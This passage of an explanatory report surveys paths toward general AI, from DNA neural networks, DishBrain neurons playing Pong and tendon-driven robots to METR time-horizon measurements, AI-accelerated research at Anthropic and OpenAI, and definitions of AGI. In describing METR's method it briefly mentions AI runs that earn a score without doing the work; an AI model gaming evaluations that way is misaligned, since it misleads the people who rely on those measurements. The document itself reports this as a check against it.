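The researchers tested the network with a guessing game about four scientists. The network stored the answers to four yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the scientist was British. A player thought of one of the four and added strands for some of the answers. Coloured light then showed which scientist fitted, or that the clues were insufficient or contradictory. Each question could be answered yes, answered no or left unanswered, which gives 81 (3⁴) possible sets of clues. The researchers tried 27 of them, and the network responded correctly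 every time.

Each game took eight hours and used up the molecules, so each tube worked for only one game. The team had worked out the right concentrations by computer simulation, so the network itself had not learned about the scientists. The researchers thought even 40 neurons would be a challenge.

Any computer could play this game instantly using a list of four rows. The experiment is interesting because it showed that loose molecules in water can recall a stored pattern from part of it. But Winfree described the model neuron as an oversimplification of real ones. So the result supports the claim that a very simple kind of neural calculation can run on different materials, which is much weaker than the claim that everything a brain does can run on them.

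### Reading handwritten digits

Cherry and Qian (2018), in *Scaling up molecular pattern recognition with DNA-based winner-take-all neural networks*, replaced the fixed threshold with a contest. Each neuron still computes a weighted sum, but only the neuron with the largest sum switches on. One of their examples uses the letters L and T on a grid of nine squares, with each letter's own filled squares as the weights:

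| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| T | 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| L with a square missing | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 |

The damaged letter shares four filled squares with the L and two with the T, so the sums are 4 and 2, and the L neuron wins.

In the test tube, a molecule called an annihilator has a toehold at each end. If a strand from only one sum attaches, it eventually falls off. If strands from two different sums attach at opposite ends, the annihilator splits and turns both strands into waste. Ideally, 4 units of L and 2 of T would leave 2 of L and no T, and a slower reaction would amplify the remaining L. Cherry and Qian made annihilation about 100 times faster than amplification so that most of the scarcer strand would disappear before it could produce a signal. The method became less reliable when the two sums were close or when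 both were large.

They then used it on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection for testing machine learning. They reduced each image to a grid of 100 squares with exactly 20 filled in, and represented each filled square with its own DNA strand. A network for telling sixes from sevens recognised test images that differed from the stored digit in up to 30 of the 100 squares.

Cherry and Qian arranged the digits 1 to 9 in three rows and three columns and held one contest to find the row and another to find the column. This needed six different annihilators, whereas a contest between every pair of digits would have needed 36. The network of 225 kinds of molecule gave the right answer for 99 example images.

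These successes came from selected images. The first test used 36 sixes and sevens from the 90% that were not close to the borderline between the two digits. In the nine-digit network, the grouping made many images impossible to classify. Cherry and Qian calculated that the network could recognise 47% of the collection in principle, and that 48% of those were clear enough for a practical test. This left about 23% of all the images, whereas ordinary software reads more than 99% of MNIST digits correctly.

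### A DNA network that learns

An electronic computer had also set the weights of the 2018 network. Qian (2025) points out in *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* that this limited such systems to tasks people had chosen in advance. She and Cherry then built a network that learns from examples inside the test tube.

Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems* (2025) describes a network whose memory is a set of "molecular wires" that start switched off. During training, the researchers add strands that represent a handwritten digit and its correct answer. The reactions switch on wires between the digit's features and that answer. After several examples, the concentrations of certain strands record which features go with which answer, and the network uses them to classify new digits. It might glow red for a 0 and blue for a 1. Qian reports that the same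 set of molecules can learn different sets of patterns, depending on the examples.

This is an advance on the earlier networks. Huang and Noh (2025), in *DNA Circuits That Learn*, emphasise that the reactions need no enzymes and that learning and classification take place in a single tube. But the network still performs poorly by the standards of electronics. *A Profile in Courage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the accuracy as 53% to 81%, depending on the digit. The network uses about 1,200 different pieces of DNA, and the researchers cannot reset it after use. It retains what it has learned for at least several days, or months if frozen.

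The project's history is another reason not to extrapolate from it. The work took seven years. Cherry and Qian spent the first three trying to repair one design, but each solution caused a problem somewhere else, and they eventually threw it away and started again. More parts meant more unwanted reactions, a problem that would be worse in a larger network.

The review *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* mentions a DNA network that sorts patterns of 144 bits into 32 categories. In October 2025, Qian and Tianqi Song published DNA circuits that heat can recharge, so at least some designs are no longer limited to a single use. In Caltech's *Heat-Rechargeable Design Powers Nanoscale Molecular Machines* (2025), Qian imagines drugs that keep learning to fight new diseases and aircraft coatings that repair their own cracks, perhaps in the coming decades. Such uses need small amounts of computation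 in places where a chip cannot go, so DNA would not have to compete with chips. None of the DNA networks has contributed to the language models behind the recent progress in AI.

### Living neurons that play Pong

In DishBrain, the best-known experiment with living neurons, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected neurons on a chip to a simple version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Some of the neurons came from the brains of mouse embryos, and the team grew others from human stem cells. Each chip held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, a 2023 paper on the ethics of the experiment. The chip's electrodes could record the cells' activity and stimulate them.

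The game formed a loop:

1. Eight electrodes stimulated one area of the culture. The choice of electrode and the rate of the pulses, between 4 and 40 a second, indicated where the ball was.
2. A computer measured the activity in other areas. Activity in some of them moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular burst.
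4. If it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

Neurons in a dish have no obvious incentive to win, so the team relied on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. It holds that living systems change their expectations or actions to make what they sense less surprising. If the theory applied here, the cells should come to avoid misses, because misses led to unpredictable input.

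The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions. The average rally became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not in any of the three control groups: chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a paddle driven by random noise. The noise-driven paddle moved more than the one controlled by neurons but hit the ball no more often, so extra movement cannot explain the improvement. Electrically inactive cells also failed to improve.

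A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual stimulation after a hit or a miss. Others received none, and in a third group the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over a session. All three groups could sense the ball, so information about its position was not enough to produce the improvement.

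These controls provide good evidence that the neurons adapted to the game, but the cells did not become good at it. The human cells at first played worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. By the end they had longer average rallies than every control group, but for rallies of more than three hits they beat only the random-noise control. The cells adjusted within a session, but their performance did not rise significantly over three days of testing, so there is little sign that they built up a lasting skill.

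The explanation is less certain than the improvement. After a miss, silence made the cells' activity more disordered than unpredictable stimulation did. If the cells learn by avoiding disorder, one might expect them to improve at least as much with silence, but they improved less. Kagan and colleagues caution that disorder in the cells' activity need not match disorder in the stimulation, so this result does not refute the theory.

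### Is a dish of neurons sentient?

The title of the DishBrain paper caused more argument than its results. Kagan and colleagues wrote that the cultures would meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people use "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not measure. In 2023 a large group of researchers led by the neuroscientist Fuat Balcı objected in the same journal to the claims of sentience and intelligence. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined their terms and that the field needed an agreed vocabulary.

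The definition is very broad. A thermostat that learned when people were at home would nearly meet it, since it responds to a sensor and adapts. Calling the cultures adaptive instead would change none of the paper's results, and readers would be less likely to imagine a mind in the dish. Whether larger cultures could one day feel anything is a separate and serious question.

Several of the authors, including Kagan, worked for Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne. The paper suggests that general intelligence made from living neurons could arrive before AGI because biological systems are efficient. The company's employees had a commercial interest in this prediction, and neurons from two species playing Pong are very little evidence for it.

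In March 2025 the company launched the CL1, a box that contains human neurons on a chip and the equipment to keep them alive. It advertised a price of about $35,000 and said the cells would survive for up to six months. Customers can also rent access over the internet. A Swiss company, FinalSpark, rents out access to small clumps of human brain tissue, called organoids, and claims that living processors could use far less energy than chips. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, have used electrical training signals to make mouse organoids better at balancing a simulated pole on a cart.

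Efficient learning is the most plausible advantage of such systems. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared DishBrain with standard learning algorithms and found that the neurons did better when both had the same short playing time. But an algorithm, unlike a culture, can usually practise a computer game for as long as necessary and at many times normal speed. Nobody has shown that a bigger culture would learn harder tasks.

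Even a great success in this field would be hard to count as evidence for true AI, because we already know that living neurons can produce human intelligence. If a culture of neurons ever reached that level, people would disagree about whether its makers had built a machine or grown a brain.

### Tendons and artificial muscles

Other researchers have copied how the body moves. Most robots have a motor at each joint, but in a tendon-driven limb the motors sit further away and pull on cables, much as forearm muscles move the fingers. This keeps the moving parts light. Elastic cables also soften collisions, which makes the robot safer near people.

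Because a cable can pull but not push, a hinge needs two, one on each side, like the biceps and triceps. If both cables act at a distance r from the centre of the joint and pull with forces f₁ and f₂, the turning force is r(f₁ − f₂). With r at 2 centimetres, a turning force of 1 newton metre needs a difference of 50 newtons. The cables could pull with 50 and 0 newtons or with 150 and 100, and the joint would turn equally hard. With suitably elastic cables, the second choice makes the joint stiffer, as when a person tenses an arm. The controller therefore has to choose among endless combinations of forces for every movement.

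The problem grows with the number of joints because some cables cross several of them. Cables also stretch and rub, and their leverage changes as the limb bends. An engineer can describe a rigid industrial arm accurately with a few equations, but a model of a body with elastic cables is usually inaccurate enough to matter.

Artificial muscles shorten without a motor winding in a cable. The classic design, the McKibben muscle, dates from the 1950s and consists of a rubber tube inside a braided sleeve. When air or liquid fills the tube, the sleeve gets fatter and shorter. Without friction, its pull would be

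F = (πD²p / 4)(3cos²θ − 1),

where p is the pressure, θ is the angle between the threads and the length of the muscle, and D is the diameter that the sleeve would have if θ were 90°. As the muscle shortens, θ increases and the pull weakens, reaching zero at about 54.7°. A muscle that starts at 20° could shorten by 39% at most, and real ones manage less. The pull thus depends on the muscle's length as well as its pressure. Friction between the threads also makes it different when the muscle is lengthening and when it is shortening, so a controller cannot simply set the pressure and expect a known force.

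ECCEROBOT, a European project that began in 2009, combined plastic bones with elastic tendons and dozens of small electric motors in a human-like upper body. Its researchers hoped that a body built like a person's would help them understand how people think. The robot could move its arms, but it showed no sign of human-like thought. Control was a central difficulty because the robot was so elastic that moving one part disturbed the rest of the body.

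In 2016, engineers at the University of Tokyo presented Kengoro, a humanoid robot about as tall as a person, with 174 degrees of freedom, including those in its hands. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving, such as bending a knee, and many humanoid robots of the time had about 30. Kengoro has 116 "muscles", each an electric motor that winds in a cable. Water seeps through its porous metal bones and evaporates to cool the motors, a form of sweating that allowed it to do push-ups for eleven minutes. This was excellent mechanical engineering, but a push-up is a fixed exercise that requires almost no understanding of the world.

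In February 2025, Clone Robotics, a company founded in Poland, released a video of a robot called Protoclone. The company claimed the robot had more than 200 degrees of freedom and 1,000 fluid-filled artificial muscles. The video showed it moving its limbs while suspended from above, but not walking or doing useful work.

A more practical design is NEO, a household robot that uses motors and tendons. Its maker, 1X, began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000 and says each hand has 22 degrees of freedom. When a reporter from the *Wall Street Journal* tried it that month, it could load a dishwasher slowly, but an employee with a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did.

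### Does intelligence need a body?

ECCEROBOT was based on a theory that many roboticists take seriously. Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued around 1990 that AI researchers had wrongly started with reasoning instead of perception and movement. Life took more than three billion years to produce animals that see and move as well as people do, while writing is only about five thousand years old. He inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard parts, and that reasoning may be fairly simple once a system can do both.

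Brooks also thought that the AI programs of the time avoided the real problem, which was the difficult work of deciding which facts mattered. The programmer did that work by telling the machine, for example, that a room contained a chair and that people can sit on chairs, and the machine then drew conclusions. A robot in a real room has to decide which facts matter itself. Brooks built insect-like robots that reacted directly to their sensors without a detailed internal map, and his six-legged Genghis could walk over rough ground this way.

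Rolf Pfeifer, one of the leading researchers on ECCEROBOT, added that a body can do part of the work people attribute to the brain. Some simple walking machines go down a gentle slope with no motor or computer, because the shape and weight of their legs produce a steady step. A brain that controls such legs has less to calculate. This is a strong argument about walking, but it does not show that a machine needs a body for abstract reasoning, such as proving a theorem.

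Hans Moravec drew nearly the opposite conclusion in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). He agreed with Brooks that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting perception and movement. But industrial robots had shown that adequate arms already existed, and what was missing was a computer powerful enough to control them. He estimated how powerful it would have to be from the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye:

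1. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. In Moravec's experience, efficient software needs at least 100 instructions for one detection. To match the retina, a computer must therefore execute about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits. Multiplying by that figure and rounding up gives 100 trillion, or 10¹⁴, instructions a second.

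A home computer in 2008 was about 10,000 times too slow. Closing that gap takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 20 years if speed doubles every 18 months and 27 if it doubles every two years. Moravec expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

The figure of 10¹⁴ matches the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's estimates for emulating a brain, but their more realistic models need far more. Moravec's third step is the weakest because it assumes that every gram of brain does as much computation as a gram of retina. Loeb's objection that different parts of the nervous system perform very different computations applies to this assumption.

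Moravec also said that if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after computers had matched the whole brain, this would count against his view, because brains might have an ability that computers do not. By his estimate, computers have now reached that point, since a single processor of the kind that AI companies use exceeds 10¹⁴ operations a second. Robots remain far behind people at ordinary housework. This shows that processing speed was not enough, but it doesn't prove that computers lack some special ability, because the right software may simply take longer. His shorter-term forecast, that person-sized robots would be able to dust and take out the rubbish by 2010, had already failed.

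Brooks and Moravec both expected machines to master perception and movement before abstract thought. In Moravec's plan, robots would reach the level of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey, and only after that would they reason like people. AI has since developed in a different order. Language models, which have no bodies and learn mostly from text and images, now write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems.

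A supporter of Brooks could reply that these models depend on bodies indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text. That may well be true, but it means a machine can acquire a great deal of intelligence without a body of its own. Bodies matter more if the standard is HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because that includes physical work.

Robots have begun to benefit from AI that was developed without them. In 2023, Google DeepMind trained a model called RT-2 on text and images from the web as well as recordings of robot movements. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, a robot running the model chose a toy dinosaur, which required knowledge that was not in the robot recordings. The model could apply movements it had already learned to new objects and instructions, but it did not learn new movements from the web data. For those, it still needed examples of a robot performing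 them.

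## What measurements of current AI systems show

Measurements of the leading AI systems are better evidence about timing than theory or laboratory experiments, because they show what AI can do today and how quickly it is improving. But most of them cover tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Much human work can't be checked this way, and people who study the measurements disagree mainly about how far the results apply to that work.

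### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California. Its chart of time horizons is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four main steps:

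1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses expert estimates instead.
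3. It gives the AI system suitable tools and lets it attempt each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the system earned the score without doing the work.
4. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is a logistic one. If t is the length of the task and p is the chance of success, one way to write it is

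p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50% time horizon and b shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and b is 1. The system then has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, a 20% chance with a 64-hour task and an 80% chance with a 4-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 4 hours. If b were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 16 hours, but the 80% horizon would be only one hour.

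The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A system's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. When METR looked at tasks of roughly the length that GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, could complete half the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

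The professionals were also new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR adds that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

### From minutes to a working week

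Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. That is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

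The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". A good estimate needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and this model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR had enlarged its collection of tasks only a month earlier. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with the larger collection, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. But in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

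Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations for METR on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added more open-ended tasks and some that they estimated would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about four months on the earlier chart. At the earlier rate it would grow 8-fold in a year, and at the new rate it would grow about 10-fold.

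The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, but other press accounts differ on this point, so that verdict is less certain than the models' general weakness on tasks requiring judgement.

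One likely reason for the gap is the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of answers. It is much harder to use for decisions like choosing a new research direction, where nobody can tell for months whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised by the weak results on open-ended tasks.

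Time horizons are therefore strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-specified technical work, but weaker evidence about true AI, because a generally intelligent machine would also have to decide what is worth doing.

### Other measures of progress

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. The index avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 is not twice as good as 75, and no score marks human-level intelligence.

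The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the best scores on the index have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the company's own progress has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months.

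These figures are close to METR's 3.6 months but do not independently confirm it. The rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested, and both measures rely mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Scores on individual benchmarks can rise much faster. In March 2025, the non-profit ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The best AI systems scored below 5% when the benchmark was released. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%.

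Such scores depend partly on the harness, the software that decides what a model sees, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, at less than a dollar per puzzle. The company Poetiq then put the same model into a harness that made it propose a solution, test it on the examples and revise it. The score rose to 54% and the cost to about $31 per puzzle. The 31% score is fairer for comparing Gemini 3 Pro with other models under equal conditions, but it understates what a determined user could get out of the model.

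Mathematics has produced the most dramatic claims. In November 2026 there were reports that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. A proof would be one of the greatest achievements in mathematics. Zvi mentions a "claimed Lean proof" obtained with Anthropic's Claude in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line, which makes them harder to get wrong than ordinary proofs. But the claim adds nothing to the evidence until mathematicians confirm that the statement in the file really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't assume something equivalent to it.

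### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same. This could make progress far faster than past trends suggest. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on AI companies' own statements about this process, so METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attracted a lot of attention when it appeared on 5 November.

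METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company gave them data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with its staff. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

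Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had recently published an estimate of about 1.7, and that newer internal models, which the public cannot yet use, raised it to 1.9.

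Anthropic's progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its training computing power more quickly than before. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to using AI in research and development. On a simple reading, AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the rate of progress, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was very uncertain about the 80% figure, so it is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement.

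Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because it came from quick, informal polls and because one person's productivity is not the same as a whole company's.

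Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the figure of 12 may nevertheless be about right. She works at METR but took no part in the study. Her argument has three steps:

1. The capability of a model depends on its training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If capability improves twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, the algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she assumes two to three times.
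2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). To double it with the same computers, a company needs four times as much labour, and to triple it, nine times.
3. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace for several months may therefore require about ten times as much effective labour.

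By this argument, a company could double its progress only if its researchers worked far more than twice as fast. But the result depends heavily on assuming that labour and computers matter equally. If labour counted for two-thirds and computers for one-third, doubling or tripling progress would take only about three to five times as much labour. The employees' estimate of 12 is weak evidence either way, because METR had good reasons to distrust it.

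### Why outsiders cannot check the result

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

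Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if the findings are right, but without the details, anyone who doubts the findings cannot test them.

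Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could attract investors, though evidence of a dangerous acceleration could deter them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage. Still, METR did not fully endorse Anthropic's position. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

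METR also lists reasons its figure could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The estimate could also be too low, because automating more research tasks may speed up progress again.

Naam agrees that Anthropic has accelerated but attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year fits this view, since it is only about 1.2 times the 14 points Epoch AI reports for leading models in general. The two rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, however. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that the whole industry has doubled its speed.

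According to Naam's summary of an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and it remains unclear how much of the gain came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and computers for experiments, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

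If higher spending is causing the faster progress, a company can sustain it only by continuing to increase its budget at the new pace, which investors may eventually refuse to fund. If AI is the cause, each improvement could help produce the next. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the following 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

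### What AI does inside OpenAI and Google

The tasks in METR's collection are artificial, even if professionals find them realistic. AI companies can also measure how often AI succeeds at work their researchers actually need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, complete research tasks on their own:

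| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress, but the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in both groups. Their success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to iXBT, OpenAI warned that the figures may also reflect changes in the tasks researchers chose to hand over.

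Researchers value the agents. Typical use in October would have cost about $2,400 per researcher per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months and, in answer to a separate question, 40% of the team's members. But OpenAI's specialists said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people. The specialists also thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, which agrees with METR's results on judgement.

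Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses such data to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for failures caused by unclear requests and faulty tools rather than by the AI. METR time horizons estimated from capability scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Influential forecasts rest on such horizons, so he thinks the forecasters should now give real-world data more weight.

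Part of the gap comes from the way METR measures time. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the project might do a task up to ten times faster than the professionals METR paid. Sixteen minutes of an expert's time could then correspond to 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. Ten times is an upper estimate, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

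A 33-fold gap might also close quickly. It amounts to about five doublings, which would take a year and a half if the real-world horizon doubled every 3.6 months. Naam replies that it is growing much more slowly than that. OpenAI's own percentages give some support to this. Suppose the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 3 and 6 hours, and fit a curve of METR's kind to the results for each month:

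| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| b (steepness) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 141 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a rate of about one doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they rely on extending a curve through two points to tasks far shorter than either. Even so, they show how people can see rapid progress or very little in the same data, depending on whether they look at 50% or 80% success.

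The success rate an AI agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. A researcher who can check a result in a minute may find an agent useful even if it succeeds only half the time. A company that wanted to replace the researcher would need a rate far above 80%, because a project consists of many steps. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success and nobody corrects mistakes, the whole project has only about an 11% chance of success.

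Naam's evidence also has limits. Researchers choose which tasks to give to AI, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Companies also have to estimate how long a person would have taken, because nobody repeats the work without AI. METR's tasks avoid these problems but are less messy than real work. The company data are better for judging how much research AI can take over today, while METR's are better for comparing successive models.

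These measurements make it harder to believe that progress has stalled or that human-level AI must be centuries away, but none of them shows that true AI is inevitable. They are consistent with a long period in which AI does most of the work that can be checked and people still make the important decisions.

### Does AGI already exist?

Some people, including some of the AI researchers who answer surveys, think true AI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued this in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They emphasised the generality of language models. Earlier AI systems each did one job, but a single language model could discuss almost any subject, work in several languages and attempt tasks its makers had not planned for. They compared such models to ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable but could already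 run many kinds of program.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, sets a higher standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, including reasoning, mathematics and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which adults do every day. GPT-5 was not AGI by this definition, though later models would probably score higher.

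The two sides agree about most of what the models can do but disagree about whether true AI must be good at everything an educated adult can do, or only able to attempt a very wide range of tasks. More test results will not settle that question, because it is about how to define the term.

Definitions based on work are stricter in other ways. The Indian Express describes AGI as a level at which automated systems outperform people on most tasks. Current models may well qualify if the tasks are short questions with clear answers, but probably not if they are research tasks of two to four hours, since OpenAI reported that its agents failed at more than half of those. Sarma and colleagues require human-level performance in most economically valuable work, much of which no one has measured in this way.

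Some people would instead recognise AGI by its ability to design and build its own successor without help. McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so current systems do not meet that standard. They most clearly fall short of high-level machine intelligence as Grace and colleagues define it, because a single task that people still do better is enough to rule it out, and scoring philosophical arguments is one such task.

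## Forecasts built from trends and models

Forecasters have to make assumptions about the future to turn a measurement of today's AI into a date. The most cautious forecasts assume only that researchers will keep trying, and are based on how many years they have already tried without success. Others compare the computing power engineers can afford with the amount that a human brain, or the evolution that produced it, might have needed. The newest forecasts extrapolate from AI's recent improvement and give by far the earliest dates.

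### Counting the years of failure

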